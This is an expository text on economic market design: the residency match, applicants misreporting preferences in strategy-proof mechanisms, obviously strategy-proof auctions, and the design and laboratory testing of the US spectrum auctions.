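Roth and Peranson report a common view that the few applicants affected had much more at stake than the hospitals. A hospital may barely distinguish its seventh choice from its seventeenth, but a doctor knows whether she would rather live in Seattle or Miami. This view strengthened the case for letting applicants propose, and student organisations lobbied hard for the change. Because it would do little harm to any group of hospitals, the bitter dispute that many people had expected did not happen, and the board voted for it unanimously.

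### Who could have gained by misreporting?

The students had also worried that applicants could game the match. There were too many possible false lists to test every one for every applicant, but theory narrowed the search. In a simple market where hospitals propose, any applicant who can gain from a false list can gain just as much by removing choices from the bottom of her true list.

In the earlier market of three applicants and three hospitals, for example, Ana's true ranking is Lake, City, Hill, and she gets City when hospitals propose. If she lists only Lake, she has to reject City's offer. City then makes an offer to Chloe, who drops Lake to accept it, and Lake makes an offer to Ana. But an applicant who cuts her list too short can end up with no job, as Ben would have if he had listed only City.

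To see whether shortened lists were also a good guide in the real market, Roth and Peranson checked that choices below the job an applicant received had almost no influence on the match. They then looked for applicants who could gain by shortening their lists. Rerunning the match separately for each applicant would have taken too much computing, so they started by shortening everyone's list at once, ending each just above the job that person had received.

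With the 1993 lists and the old algorithm, this meant cutting 17,209 lists. Of these applicants, 4,546 got a better job and the rest got none. But some winners had gained only because others' lists were cut too. The researchers therefore restored the losers' lists, kept the winners' lists short and ran the match again. This time 2,093 did better than with their full lists. They repeated this until everyone with a short list gained, which left 22 people. This is an upper limit, since some of the 22 may have benefited from one another's short lists.

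Over the five years, the upper limit was 11 to 22 applicants a year under the old algorithm and 0 to 9 under the new one. The old algorithm's figures are close to the number of applicants who would have done better under the new one, as the theory of simple markets predicts.

Hospitals could gain slightly more often when applicants proposed, which also fits the theory. At most 36 of about 3,700 programmes could have gained by shortening their lists in 1995, and a closer check reduced this to 22. Programmes can also understate how many posts they have, hoping to fill the rest outside the match. Under the new algorithm, at most 32 programmes in any year could have improved their other matches this way.

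### Had applicants already gamed the match?

All these results assume that the submitted lists are truthful. But critics of the old algorithm suspected that applicants were already misreporting, and successful misreporting would not show in the lists. If Ana lists only Lake, the stated rankings have just one stable matching, so the outcome is the same whichever side proposes, and nobody appears to gain by lying. A researcher who saw only the lists would miss Ana's misreport and conclude that the market left no room for gaming.

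The data from past matches could therefore mean either that participants had few opportunities to gain by misreporting their preferences or that they had already used them all. In the second case, a new algorithm could have led people to submit quite different lists, and affected many more of them than the reruns suggested.

Roth and Peranson simulated markets with randomly generated preferences, so they knew what everyone truly preferred. Each market had equal numbers of applicants and hospitals, one post per hospital and no couples. They counted the applicants whose job depended on which side proposed. In a simple market, these are the only applicants who can gain by misreporting their preferences when hospitals propose.

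When every simulated applicant ranked every hospital, there was a lot of room for gaming the match. With 1,000 applicants, more than 90% got different jobs depending on whether applicants or hospitals proposed, and the share rose as the market grew. But real applicants rank only programmes where they have interviewed, and most listed fewer than 15. When simulated applicants each listed 15 hospitals in a market of more than 10,000, fewer than 0.1% got different jobs.

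The simulated rate is about the same as the rate in the real match, although nobody in the simulations misreported their preferences. The real rate can therefore be explained without assuming that applicants were dishonest, though the simulations cannot prove that they were honest. Random preferences also made this a demanding test, because fewer people get different jobs in different stable matchings when applicants agree more about which hospitals are best and hospitals agree more about which applicants are best.

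A lie helps only through its effects on other people, as Ana's did. In a large market, a rejection can also start a chain of new offers, but the lie helps only if the chain leads back to the person who told it. Short lists make this unlikely because they leave many applicants and posts unmatched, and the chain will probably end with one of them first, whereas almost nothing stops it when lists are long.

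Roth concluded that advisers should tell students to report their true preferences. About one applicant in a thousand could gain by misreporting, but applicants cannot tell whether they are that one, and the rest can only hurt themselves. This is weaker than showing that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, but it supports the same advice.

It applies only to the lists, however. Applicants and hospitals choose their interviews before they submit lists, and the experiments began after that stage. A student who doesn't apply to a famous hospital because she expects a rejection may be making a strategic mistake that no analysis of submitted lists can detect.

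### How many couples are too many?

The simulations suggested theorems that nobody had yet proved. In 2005, the computer scientists Nicole Immorlica and Mohammad Mahdian proved one for markets without couples in which applicants have random preferences and short lists. They showed that as such a market grows, the share of participants who could gain by misreporting their preferences shrinks towards zero.

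Kojima and colleagues added couples to the model and proved that, under several conditions, the probability that a stable matching exists approaches 100% as the market grows. Doctors' preference lists must not get longer as the market grows. No hospital can be vastly more popular than another, and every hospital must be willing to hire any doctor. Most importantly, the number of couples must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of hospitals.

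Their proof uses a procedure that places the single doctors first and then the couples, one at a time. The procedure fails if anyone applies to a hospital where a member of another couple has already applied. If it finishes, the matching is stable, so they only had to show that it almost always finishes in a large market.

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem, which asks how many people it takes before two are likely to share a birthday. With *m* couples and *n* hospitals, there are about *m*²/2 pairs of couples, and the chance that a given pair applies to the same hospital is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. Such collisions remain rare only if *m*² is much smaller than *n*. Single doctors displaced by couples could also cause trouble, but short lists leave many posts vacant, so these doctors will probably find a vacant post before causing any.

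They also proved that honesty is an approximate equilibrium in such markets under a closely related mechanism. If everyone else is honest, nobody can expect to gain more than a very small amount by misreporting. Like Vickrey's formula for ordinary sealed-bid auctions, this guarantee depends on what other people do.

The researchers checked their result against nine years of data from the American match for psychology interns, which had about 3,000 single applicants and 19 couples a year. They found a stable matching for every year. An older theorem guarantees stability if every couple's preferences satisfy a condition that largely rules out complements, but only one of the 167 couples met it. The market's size therefore explained its stability better than any restriction on couples' preferences. Each couple left about three single applicants with a less preferred job.

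But the doctors' market had too many couples for this argument to apply. In 2010 it had about 16,000 single doctors and 800 couples, far more couples than the square root of 16,000, which is about 126 (Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim, 2014, *Stability in Large Matching Markets with Complementarities*). With that many couples, some are bound to interfere with one another, yet the NRMP had found a stable matching every year.

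Their explanation is that one couple displacing another does no harm unless the displacements form a cycle. If a new couple displaces an earlier one, their own algorithm moves the new couple ahead in the order and starts placing couples again. The algorithm fails only if a couple sets off a chain that displaces one of its own members, or if the algorithm returns to an order it has already tried.

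With this algorithm, they proved that a stable matching almost certainly exists in a large enough market, even if the number of couples grows nearly as fast as the market. But if couples remain a fixed share of the market, the chance that no stable matching exists does not fall toward zero as the market grows. The theorem also requires more posts than applicants, though it does not require short lists.

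### The match in 2026

In 2026, 48,050 applicants submitted lists for 44,344 posts, both records, according to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026). There were 1,258 couples, one fewer than in 2025. The number of applicants has grown 2.4-fold since 1987 and the number of couples 3.6-fold, so the share of applicants who are part of a couple has risen from 3.5% to 5.2%.

The theorems establish stability only if the number of couples grows more slowly than the market, which is the opposite of this trend. That does not mean the match is about to fail. The theorems describe what happens as a market grows without limit, and they do not identify a percentage of couples at which a market of 48,000 becomes unsafe. As Ashlagi and colleagues point out, even with 16,000 doctors it is hard to distinguish nearly proportional growth from proportional growth. The record of past matches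 is better evidence. Ashlagi and colleagues found no failure in the NRMP up to 2014, and Peranson told Kojima and colleagues of only a few failures in a decade across several dozen annual markets.

Couples also match at a high rate. In 2026 it was 93.0%, close to the 93.5% for all final-year students at American MD-granting schools.

The match no longer satisfies every assumption of either theorem. It has fewer posts than applicants, whereas Ashlagi and colleagues assume more. Still, 2,862 posts went unfilled in 2026 before the second round, in which unmatched applicants compete for the remaining posts. Kojima and colleagues predict such vacancies even where applicants outnumber posts, because short lists leave some applicants and posts with no acceptable partner. Vacancies make the market more stable only if displaced applicants have listed the hospitals that have them.

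Most of the reassurance therefore depends on lists being short. Around 2010, applicants listed about seven to nine programmes on average, or roughly 0.3% of those available. Doctors now send many more applications than in the 1990s, and in many specialties they can attach a limited number of "preference signals" to show which programmes interest them most. Both changes affect who gets an interview, but the algorithm uses only the lists submitted afterwards. More applications lengthen those lists only if they lead to more interviews per applicant.

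Roth and Peranson attributed short lists to the cost of interviewing. Video interviews reduce that cost. If applicants used them to interview at many more programmes, the choice of proposing side and the room for gaming could begin to matter again, even with the same algorithm.

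## Misreporting in mechanisms where the truth is the best strategy

The residency match advises applicants to list programmes in the order they prefer them, and hardly any could gain by doing anything else. Researchers cannot easily check whether applicants follow this advice, because a clearinghouse receives only their lists, not their preferences. They have asked applicants directly, run experiments on them, and searched real lists for choices that no plausible preference could explain.

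### Medical students after the match

In *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones (2016) analysed a survey of 561 students at 23 American medical schools. The students answered in 2012, after submitting their lists but before learning the results. Of these, 17% said their list did not give their true order of preference.

However, only 5% said they had chosen the order strategically. Another 11% gave other reasons, often a partner or a location, and some of them may have taken "preferences" to mean their opinion of the programme alone. A doctor who ranks a weaker programme first because her husband works nearby is reporting truthfully in the economist's sense. The 5% is therefore a safer estimate of how many students misunderstood the rules, although students who have repeatedly been told to be honest may be reluctant to admit that they weren't.

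Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, avoided this problem by using gift cards to set the students' preferences. Shortly after the 2017 deadline for submitting residency lists, 1,714 students from 25 medical schools took part in a simulated match with five imaginary programmes. Each programme was worth an Amazon gift card, from $50 for the best to $7.50 for the worst, and students were told that the match used the NRMP's algorithm. Every student had some chance at every programme, so any list other than all five in order of value lowered expected earnings. Even so, 23.3% submitted such a list. Most of them changed the order, and the others left programmes off.

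These students earned $18.20 on average, against $22.80 for those who listed the cards correctly. Part of this gap came from a random test score that the researchers gave each student and the programmes took into account. Students with low scores both earned less and misreported more. In the second-lowest tenth of scores, 28.6% misreported, compared with 14.0% in the second-highest. Since the scores were random, being in a weak position must itself lead people to misreport. Students who did worse on a reasoning test also misreported more often.

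Distrust of the clearinghouse explains little of the misreporting, since 97.3% of students trusted the NRMP to run its algorithm honestly. Students who had taken advice from the NRMP's website were about 10 percentage points more likely to submit a truthful list, other things equal, while advice from fellow students made no clear difference. The advice was not randomly assigned, so the website's readers may have been more careful students to begin with.

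The game is only a rough guide to what an individual did in the real match. Among students who said they had misreported to the NRMP, 33.0% misreported in the game, but so did 22.6% of the others.

Even before they enter the match, many medical students seem to believe that their competitiveness should affect how they rank programs, a mistake behind much of this misreporting. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) surveyed third-year students at one Midwestern medical school. Of the 140 who replied, 88 expected their own competitiveness to influence their list at least moderately. A student's competitiveness affects where she will match, but it is no reason to change the order of her list.

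### Turning down free scholarships

Israel's clearinghouse for graduate degrees in psychology opened in 2014 and uses a version of applicant-proposing deferred acceptance. Some programmes offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two versions separately. The scholarships are prestigious and unconditional, and ranged from about $2,000 a year to more than the median Israeli salary. An applicant who ranks the unfunded version higher, or lists only that version, is almost certainly misreporting their preferences.

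Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 in which such a mistake could show up, and found it in 137 (19.5%). Two of the three economists had proposed the new system, and they had tried hard to prevent misreporting. Every email from the clearinghouse told applicants that a false list could only hurt them, and a warning popped up if someone listed only one version of a place. The true rate of misreporting is probably higher, because the count would miss, for example, an applicant who put her second-favourite university first. Roth, in the blog post *Incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020), thought this study was the first to discover systematic misreporting in a labour market clearinghouse of this kind.

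The economists also telephoned applicants after the 2015 match. Of 53 respondents whose lists contained the mistake, only 29 admitted it, so surveys like the one of American medical students may well understate the problem. Most applicants who gave a reason said they had little chance of a scholarship or wanted to improve their chances of admission. The second reason is a misunderstanding of deferred acceptance, as Ben's applications showed.

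A much larger test comes from Hungary, where about 100,000 people a year apply to college through a version of deferred acceptance. Many programmes are offered both with and without a tuition waiver. The application fee depends on the number of programmes, so adding the version with a waiver to a list that already includes the same programme without one costs nothing. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of applicants nevertheless passed up the chance of a waiver.

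### Do the mistakes cost anything?

An applicant with no chance of a scholarship loses nothing by not applying for it. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, make this point with data on Australian college admissions, where some applicants listed the full-fee version of a course and left out the cheaper one. Most of these mistakes did not affect the applicant's placement.

They then define an equilibrium in which people may make such harmless mistakes, and prove that in large markets its outcomes are close to stable even if many of the lists are false. If they are right, a clearinghouse can produce nearly the same matching as it would from honest lists. Economists who treat the lists as a record of what people want would still draw wrong conclusions, since an applicant may leave out her favourite college if she expects to be rejected.

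Much of the other evidence fits this account. In Israel, applicants whom no programme would accept were about twice as likely to make the scholarship mistake as other applicants. The Hungarian government cut the number of funded places in business, law and the social sciences by 81% in 2012, and the rate of mistakes in those fields more than quadrupled, according to an earlier draft, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018). People appear to stop asking for things they think they can't get.

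But applicants are often wrong about what is out of reach. In Hungary, between 12.3% and 18.7% of the mistakes lost the applicant a waiver or a better place, and the average loss was $6,600. So roughly 1.4% to 2.1% of all applicants there made a harmful mistake. The share of mistakes that were harmful was lower in Israel, where between 3 and 10 of the 130 applicants who made the mistake lost a scholarship.

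Saving effort also cannot explain every harmless mistake. In 73 of the 137 Israeli lists, the applicant included the funded place but put it below the unfunded one, which takes as much work as the correct order. Meisner offers a different defence, that people care about what they report as well as what they get. An applicant might then rationally avoid asking for a scholarship so as not to be refused. The Rees-Jones and Skowronek experiment found no support for one version of this idea, in which people want to rank their likely result highly. The researchers asked a random half of the students to name the programme they expected to get and reminded them of it as they made their lists. If that version were right, this should have increased misreporting, but it had no detectable effect.

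Costly mistakes also affect other people. In Hungary, richer applicants were more likely to make them, and the waivers they gave up went to applicants who were poorer on average. More people got into college as a result, because many applicants would attend only with a waiver. These gains partly offset the losses from the mistakes, but an applicant who gives up a waiver still has to pay $6,600.

### Sealed bids and rising prices

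Misreporting is just as common in auctions. In 1987 John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin tested whether people discover that honesty is the dominant strategy in a second-price auction. They told each subject what an imaginary prize was worth to her, and paid the winner that value minus the price. Some subjects bid in sealed second-price auctions, and others in clock auctions, in which the price rises step by step and each bidder decides only when to drop out. The last remaining bidder wins at the price where her final rival dropped out.

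The two auctions should produce the same price, equal to the second-highest value. In *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, Li (2024) reports that this happened in 76% of the clock auctions and at most 20% of the sealed ones, and that 30 rounds of practice did not close the gap. The usual mistake in sealed auctions was to bid too much. In *Implementing Efficient Multi-Object Auction Institutions*, Kagel and Levin (2006) describe the overbidding as small but consistent. Overbidding is tempting because a higher bid improves the chance of winning and often causes no loss, so bidders are slow to learn to avoid it.

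Shengwu Li proposed a theory of the difference in 2017. The truthful strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a participant could first depart from it, the worst outcome she could still get by staying truthful is at least as good as the best she could get by departing. A mechanism in which this holds for every participant is obviously strategy-proof.

The table applies this test to our bidder, who values a painting at $100.

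| Situation | Truthful action | Worst result | Alternative | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock shows $70 | Stay in | $0 | Leave | $0 |
| Clock shows $110 | Leave | $0 | Stay in | $0 |
| Sealed bid | Bid $100 | $0 | Bid $120 | Almost $100 |

In a clock auction, a bidder who values the item at $100 does best to stay in until the price reaches $100 and then leave. At $70, following this plan means she will either win at $100 or less or buy nothing, while leaving earns her nothing for certain. At $110, leaving earns nothing, and staying earns nothing at best, if somebody else wins. At every price, the worst outcome of bidding truthfully is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating.

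The sealed auction fails because an honest bid may earn nothing, while a bid of $120 could earn almost $100 if the bidder's rivals bid next to nothing. An honest bid would have earned just as much against those rivals, but to see this she has to compare the two bids case by case, as in the proof. She doesn't need to make that comparison in the clock auction.

An obviously strategy-proof mechanism also ensures that no group of participants can all gain by lying together, unless they pay one another afterwards. A participant can see that honesty is best without knowing how the rules use other people's choices, so she needs to take less on trust. This is useful because designers make mistakes too. Li notes that the NRMP once told students that honesty was their best strategy under its old algorithm, and that Google said the same of its early advertising auctions. Both claims were false, though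 apparently made in good faith.

Deferred acceptance is not obviously strategy-proof. If Ben submits his true list, he may end up at Hill, his last choice. If he puts Lake first, at best he gets Lake. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved that no stable matching mechanism can pass Li's test in general, a result prompted by the first draft of the Israeli study. A clearinghouse that must produce stable matches therefore has to rely on applicants to work out the best strategy or take advice.

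### What makes the clock easier?

Li's own experiment covered a simple matching task as well as auctions. Groups of four students at Ohio State University ranked four cash prizes. A computer then went through the students in order of a random priority score, giving each the remaining prize she had ranked highest. Ranking the prizes from largest to smallest is the dominant strategy, yet 29.0% of lists were in some other order, and 36.1% of rounds ended with the wrong allocation. When other groups took turns picking from the remaining prizes, a mechanism that is obviously strategy-proof, only 7.2% of rounds ended with the wrong allocation.

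Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the lists from this experiment and found the same pattern as in the field. Subjects with the lowest priority scores, which were again assigned at random, were over 30 percentage points more likely to misreport than those with the highest.

These results support Li's theory but do not show that obviousness is the reason for the improvement, because a clock auction differs from a sealed one in several ways. In 2022 Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's auction experiment with three intermediate formats. In one, people submitted sealed bids, then watched a clock rise and saw at what price they would have dropped out. Bids moved significantly closer to true values, although the auction was still not obviously strategy-proof. Letting people bid on the clock itself, which makes honesty obviously dominant, added no significant improvement,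 but telling them when rivals dropped out did. Part of the clock's advantage therefore comes from framing, and part from information that, according to the theory, bidders don't need.

Kagel and Levin also stress feedback. They ran a clock auction that hid the dropouts but ended as soon as one bidder remained. Their 13 subjects overbid at first but rarely did so in the last 15 of 37 auctions. A bidder who stayed in past her value and won was certain to lose money, whereas an overbidder in a sealed auction often makes a profit. In an earlier experiment, Harstad gave bidders a printed list of prices and asked them to accept or refuse each one. They answered the same yes-or-no questions as in a clock auction but without its feedback, and their bids were scattered widely above and below their true values.

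### Better descriptions

If presentation has this much effect, a designer might keep the mechanism and describe it differently. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas developed a two-step description of deferred acceptance that makes its incentives easier to see. First, the clearinghouse sets an applicant's list aside and runs the match for everyone else, with the hospitals proposing. Her menu consists of the hospitals that still have a vacancy or would prefer her to someone they got. Then the clearinghouse gives her the hospital on the menu that she ranked highest.

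In our small market, leaving out Ana puts Chloe at City and Ben at Lake, with Hill empty. City prefers Ana to Chloe and Lake prefers Ana to Ben, so all three places are on Ana's menu. She gets Lake, her first choice, as she does under the usual procedure. Her own list doesn't affect what is on the menu, so lying could only get her a worse option from it.

In a later laboratory experiment by the same three economists and a colleague, many participants learned to calculate the results of deferred acceptance without grasping that truthful reporting was their best strategy. Explaining the incentive through a menu conveyed this better than the other explanations did. The average effect on behaviour was small, but participants who understood the point well nearly always reported truthfully.

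Simple advice may work better than explanation. Rees-Jones cites an experiment by Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov on another strategy-proof mechanism, in which telling people to be honest raised truthfulness much more than explaining the rules in detail. People must trust the designer to follow such advice, whereas an explanation is meant to make that trust unnecessary.

Small changes of wording can also alter the mistakes people make. Kagel and Levin report a clock auction for several identical items, in which people bid against computers and honesty was a dominant strategy. They compared two versions of the instructions under the same rules. When the instructions used the language of sealed bids, 46.7% of bids were too high and 17.1% too low. When the instructions used the term "clinching" instead, 18.8% were too high and 33.8% too low.

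### When honesty was a mistake

Misreporting is a sensible habit in many other settings. Until 2005 Boston assigned pupils to public schools by a rule that looks much like deferred acceptance, except that every admission was final. Each school considered the pupils who had ranked it first and admitted them in order of priority. It then considered those who had ranked it second, and so on.

Suppose Dev, Ella and Finn all like Park School best, Bridge School next and Mill School least, and each school has one place. Dev has top priority at Park, and Ella has priority over Finn at Bridge. If all three are honest, Dev gets Park, Ella gets Bridge and Finn gets Mill. But if Finn's parents realise that he has no chance at Park and list Bridge first, he gets Bridge in the first round. Ella, rejected by Park, then finds Bridge full and gets Mill. Under deferred acceptance, Bridge would have accepted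 Finn only provisionally and replaced him with Ella when she applied.

Some Boston parents understood this. A group in the west of the city met to discuss strategy and advised families to look for a good school that few others were putting first. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez showed in 2008 that parents who play such a game well can gain at the expense of honest parents. That advantage became a main argument for replacing the rule with deferred acceptance, which was supposed to remove it.

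The studies of misreporting weaken that argument without overturning it. Deferred acceptance protects Ella, who is honest, but Finn's parents may now harm him by repeating a trick that used to work. Rees-Jones and Skowronek found signs of this among medical students. Those who expected to get their first choice in the real match were less likely to be truthful in the game, which would make sense if they had learned to put attainable programmes at the top. Rees-Jones also points out that the old rule can produce assignments that every pupil prefers to their assignments under deferred acceptance. If some people will misjudge their strategy under either rule, the case for giving up those gains is less clear.

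People can even bid more truthfully when the incentive theorem is weaker. Kagel and Levin compared ways of selling two or three identical items to four bidders who each wanted two. Bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy in the sealed version, but only an equilibrium in a clock version that announces when rivals drop out, because a bidder's best response can then depend on how others react to what they see. People bid their true values significantly more often in the clock version. In the sealed version, they lost money on 17% to 29% of the higher-valued items they won.

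Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten found something similar in school choice. Under deferred acceptance, one pupil's priority at a school can set off a chain of rejections that hurts others without helping her. They tested a modified version that lets pupils waive such priorities. The modified version is not strategy-proof, yet laboratory subjects reported more truthfully than under ordinary deferred acceptance, and the assignments were more efficient. A pupil can gain by lying under the modified version, but working out how takes detailed knowledge of other people's rankings and priorities. Making the waiver compulsory raised efficiency further, but subjects reported less truthfully than when it was optional.

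## The American spectrum auctions and their tests, 1993 to the present

In 1993 Congress amended the Communications Act and directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to use auctions to allocate radio licences efficiently, which means giving them to the companies that value them most. The FCC's advisers had about a year to prepare the first auction, which opened in July 1994. They had a theory of simpler auctions and some foreign experience to draw on, but no proof that honest bidding was in any bidder's interest.

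For most of the twentieth century the government had given spectrum away. Until 1981 the FCC chose between applicants in "comparative hearings", a political process, and after that it held lotteries. According to Roth, both methods caused long delays and much rent-seeking, meaning effort spent on obtaining a valuable right rather than using it. When a licence is free and worth millions, applicants have good reason to spend heavily on lawyers for a hearing or on extra entries in a lottery. Lotteries also awarded licences without regard to who would use them best.

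The FCC hired the economist John McMillan to advise its staff and invited potential bidders to comment on the auction design. Many of the bidders hired game theorists too.

### Why sell all the licences together?

Nobody knew what a licence for a new service would be worth. If several companies make honest estimates, the highest is probably too high, so the winner of a sealed-bid auction may well overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. Careful bidders guard against it by bidding well below their estimates. In an open auction, they can see what others are willing to pay and correct their own estimates. The designers therefore chose an open auction with many rounds, in which each winner paid its own bid.

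Complements were harder to handle. In Roth's example, a company values two licences, A and B, at $100 million each if it gets both, but at only $50 million each otherwise. It would therefore pay $80 million for each if it could be sure of getting both. But if it bids more than $50 million for one, it risks a loss if it fails to win the other. Economists call this the exposure problem.

Suppose the company has the winning bid on A at $80 million while rivals keep raising the price of B. Adding B would increase the value of its licences from $50 million to $200 million, so it is willing to pay up to $150 million for B. If it gets B for $130 million, it has paid $210 million for a pair worth $200 million. If a rival goes above $150 million, the company is left with A and a loss of $30 million. A cautious company might instead stop at $50 million for each licence, and lose both to rivals who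 value them at $70 million each. The licences would then go to companies that value them at $140 million in total, rather than to the one that values the pair at $200 million.

The FCC could remove some complementarities between licences by putting frequencies that were needed together into one licence. Two-way paging needs one frequency for a powerful central transmitter and another, with less interference, for the pager's weak reply, so each licence in the 1994 auction covered a suitable pair.

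For other complements, the order and timing of the sales mattered. If the FCC sold licences one at a time, the company would have to decide how much to pay for A without knowing the price of B. Starting all the auctions together but closing each one when its bidding stopped would help only a little, because A might close while the price of B was still rising. Preston McAfee, working for Airtouch Communications, and Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, working for Pacific Bell, proposed keeping bidding open on every licence until nobody wanted to raise a bid on any of them, and the FCC adopted this rule. The company can then compare both prices before either is final. But if it holds the high bid on A and B becomes too expensive, it still has to buy A unless somebody outbids it.

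### The simultaneous multiple-round auction

The format works as follows.

1. The FCC gives each licence a number of points, which depends on the population it covers and the amount of spectrum. A bidder's deposit determines its eligibility, the total number of points it can bid for.
2. In each round, bidders submit bids on individual licences. A new bid has to exceed the standing high bid by a minimum percentage.
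3. After the round, the FCC publishes the high bids, which become the standing bids for the next round.
4. The FCC checks each bidder's activity. A bidder is active on a licence if it holds the standing high bid or has just made an acceptable new one. A bidder that is active on too few points loses eligibility and cannot get it back.
5. The auction ends for all licences at once, when nobody makes a new bid on any of them.

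Milgrom and Wilson proposed the activity rule in the fourth step. Without it, every bidder would have reason to wait and learn from the others' bids before revealing anything, and if everyone waited, there would be no bids to learn from.

For example, a bidder with 10 points of eligibility wants three licences worth 4, 3 and 3 points. If it bids only on the first, a strict rule cuts its eligibility to 4 points and it can no longer bid on all three. The FCC applied the rule more loosely at first and tightened it in stages. With a multiplier of 1.5, bidding on the 4-point licence preserves 6 points of eligibility, enough to switch later to the two smaller licences.

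The theorists contributed the simultaneous close, the activity rule and much of the reasoning behind open bidding. FCC staff made the final decisions and spent many months writing the detailed rules needed to run an auction. They kept revising these rules as bidders signalled to one another through their bids, abused the right to withdraw bids or defaulted on payments. By 2002 the FCC had run more than two dozen auctions in this format and raised many billions of dollars.

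### Package bids and the threshold problem

A simple solution to exposure is to let the company bid, say, $180 million for A and B together, so that it either gets both licences or pays nothing. The FCC discussed such package bidding before the first auction, but it faced several objections.

One problem with package bidding was its complexity. With *n* licences there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible packages, or more than a billion when *n* is 30. In the worst case, no computer could work out in a practical amount of time which combination of bids brings in the most money. Bidders could also get round the activity rule by bidding on packages they had no chance of winning, a tactic known as parking.

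Package bidding might also favour large companies, because of the threshold problem. Suppose a national company bids $90 million for licences in three regions. Three regional companies each value their own region at $40 million, and each has bid $25 million. Together they value the licences at $120 million but have bid only $75 million, so they need another $16 million to beat the national bid. If one company adds the full amount, it pays $41 million for a licence it values at $40 million. If two split it equally, each makes a profit of $7 million, while the third makes $15 million without raising its bid. Each company would therefore like the others to raise their bids, and if all three wait, the national company wins even if it values the licences at only $100 million.

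Package bidding therefore removes one source of inefficiency but may introduce another. It was unclear from theory which was worse, and there was no field evidence because nobody had yet sold spectrum this way.

### What the experiments found

The designers turned to testbeds, small working versions of a market in which people trade for real money. Charles Plott and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology ran them at several stages of the FCC's consultations. According to Roth, the purpose was to prove that a format could work at all, since nobody had data on how strong the complements in the real market were.

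John Ledyard, David Porter and Antonio Rangel compared three formats in over 130 laboratory auctions. One sold the items in sequence, another sold them simultaneously, as the FCC did, and the third allowed package bids. In easy cases, meant only to check for basic competence, the simultaneous auction was nearly as efficient as the package auction and better than the sequential one. In cases designed to stress the formats, the package auction did better than the simultaneous one.

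Congress then ordered an independent evaluation of the FCC's format. *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions*, by Banks, Olson and colleagues, reports the results, and Roth describes the same comparison under the name of the firm Cybernomics. After at least five hours of training, 150 students at the University of Arizona bid in the FCC's format and 100 bid in a package auction that the consultancy Charles River Associates had designed for the FCC. Each auction offered ten licences in two groups of five. The experimenters assigned each student a value for every licence, and in most groups they added a bonus for winning several licences or neighbouring ones.

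The table shows average efficiency, which is the total value of the licences to their winners as a percentage of the highest possible total.

| Complements | FCC's format | Package auction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99.2% |
| Low | 80.6% | 96.2% |
| Medium | 79.0% | 96.1% |
| High | 77.1% | 98.0% |

According to Roth's summary, the original format lost efficiency as complements became more important, while package bidding was largely unaffected. But most of the loss occurred between no complements and weak ones, and strengthening them further had no statistically significant effect. A designer who knew only that complements were present would already have most of the relevant information.

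The students also ran into the exposure problem. Under the FCC's format, at least one bidder lost money in about 80% of the auctions with complements, whereas nobody lost money in the package auction. The FCC's format still raised more revenue, because bidders who won only part of a package had to pay for it. These losses made up 4% to 35% of the revenue, so revenue was a misleading measure of which format worked better.

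The package auction took much longer, averaging 29.3 rounds compared with 8.9. Over 60% of the package auctions went through as many as 20 rounds in which neither the allocation nor the revenue changed.

The package auction also had a looser activity rule, with a multiplier of 3 rather than the 1 or 1.5 used in the FCC's format. Within the FCC's format, raising the multiplier from 1 to 1.5 increased average efficiency with complements from 74.5% to 82.7% when all licences carried equal points. The looser rule may therefore explain some of the package auction's advantage, but 82.7% was the best average for any version of the FCC's format, still far below 96%.

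Banks and colleagues then made the threshold problem severe. In one set of auctions, the best allocation divided the licences among small bidders, who together valued them at 430, while one large bidder valued all ten at either 301 or 350. When the large bidder's value was 301, both package auctions were fully efficient. When its value was 350 and it also wanted one of the small packages, three package auctions reached only 78% or 79% efficiency, and the FCC's format reached 59%. But in a different set of cases, the FCC's format was fully efficient all three times, while the package auction ranged from 91% to 100%. Many of these conditions were tested in only one or two auctions. The researchers concluded that choosing between the formats might require more advance knowledge of the market than anyone could obtain.

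They also saw bidders try a trick that the designers had not anticipated. Suppose a large bidder values four licences at 800, while two small bidders each value a different half at 500 and currently hold the winning bids at 50 each. The large bidder bids 600 for all four and also bids 500 for the first half alone. The small bidder who wants that half would have to pay more than it is worth to her, so she uses her eligibility elsewhere. The large bidder then cancels the bid of 500. The other small bidder can't beat 600 alone, so the large bidder wins the licences, even though the two small bidders together value them at 1,000.

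Banks and colleagues warned that such episodes formed a cycle of fixes that "need not converge". Open bidding gave bidders a reason to wait, so the FCC added an activity rule. That rule gave them a reason to park their bids, and making it more flexible lengthened the auction. Banks and colleagues recommended that, if the FCC kept open bidding, it stop letting bidders name prices and run a clock auction for each licence. In an earlier experiment with several identical items, 43 of 44 clock auctions gave the items to the bidders who valued them most.

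### From twelve packages to a clock

After a conference on package bidding in May 2000, the FCC cautiously adopted rules based largely on a proposal by Milgrom. Bidders could choose their own packages but could bid on no more than twelve, which simplified the calculations and reduced opportunities for parking. Roth compares package bidding to the residency match, where couples in effect submit package bids for pairs of jobs.

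Lawrence Ausubel and Milgrom had meanwhile analysed a simple package auction in which bidders always make the lowest allowed bid on whichever package would currently earn them the most. They found that it works like deferred acceptance, with bids in place of applications, and that several matching theorems have counterparts in it. Complements weaken the results, as they do in matching, even though complements are the reason to allow package bids.

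The FCC planned to sell frequencies in the 700 MHz band under the twelve-package rules in 2002, but that sale did not go ahead. When it auctioned the band in 2008, it allowed package bids on only one block of frequencies, and only for three packages it had defined itself.

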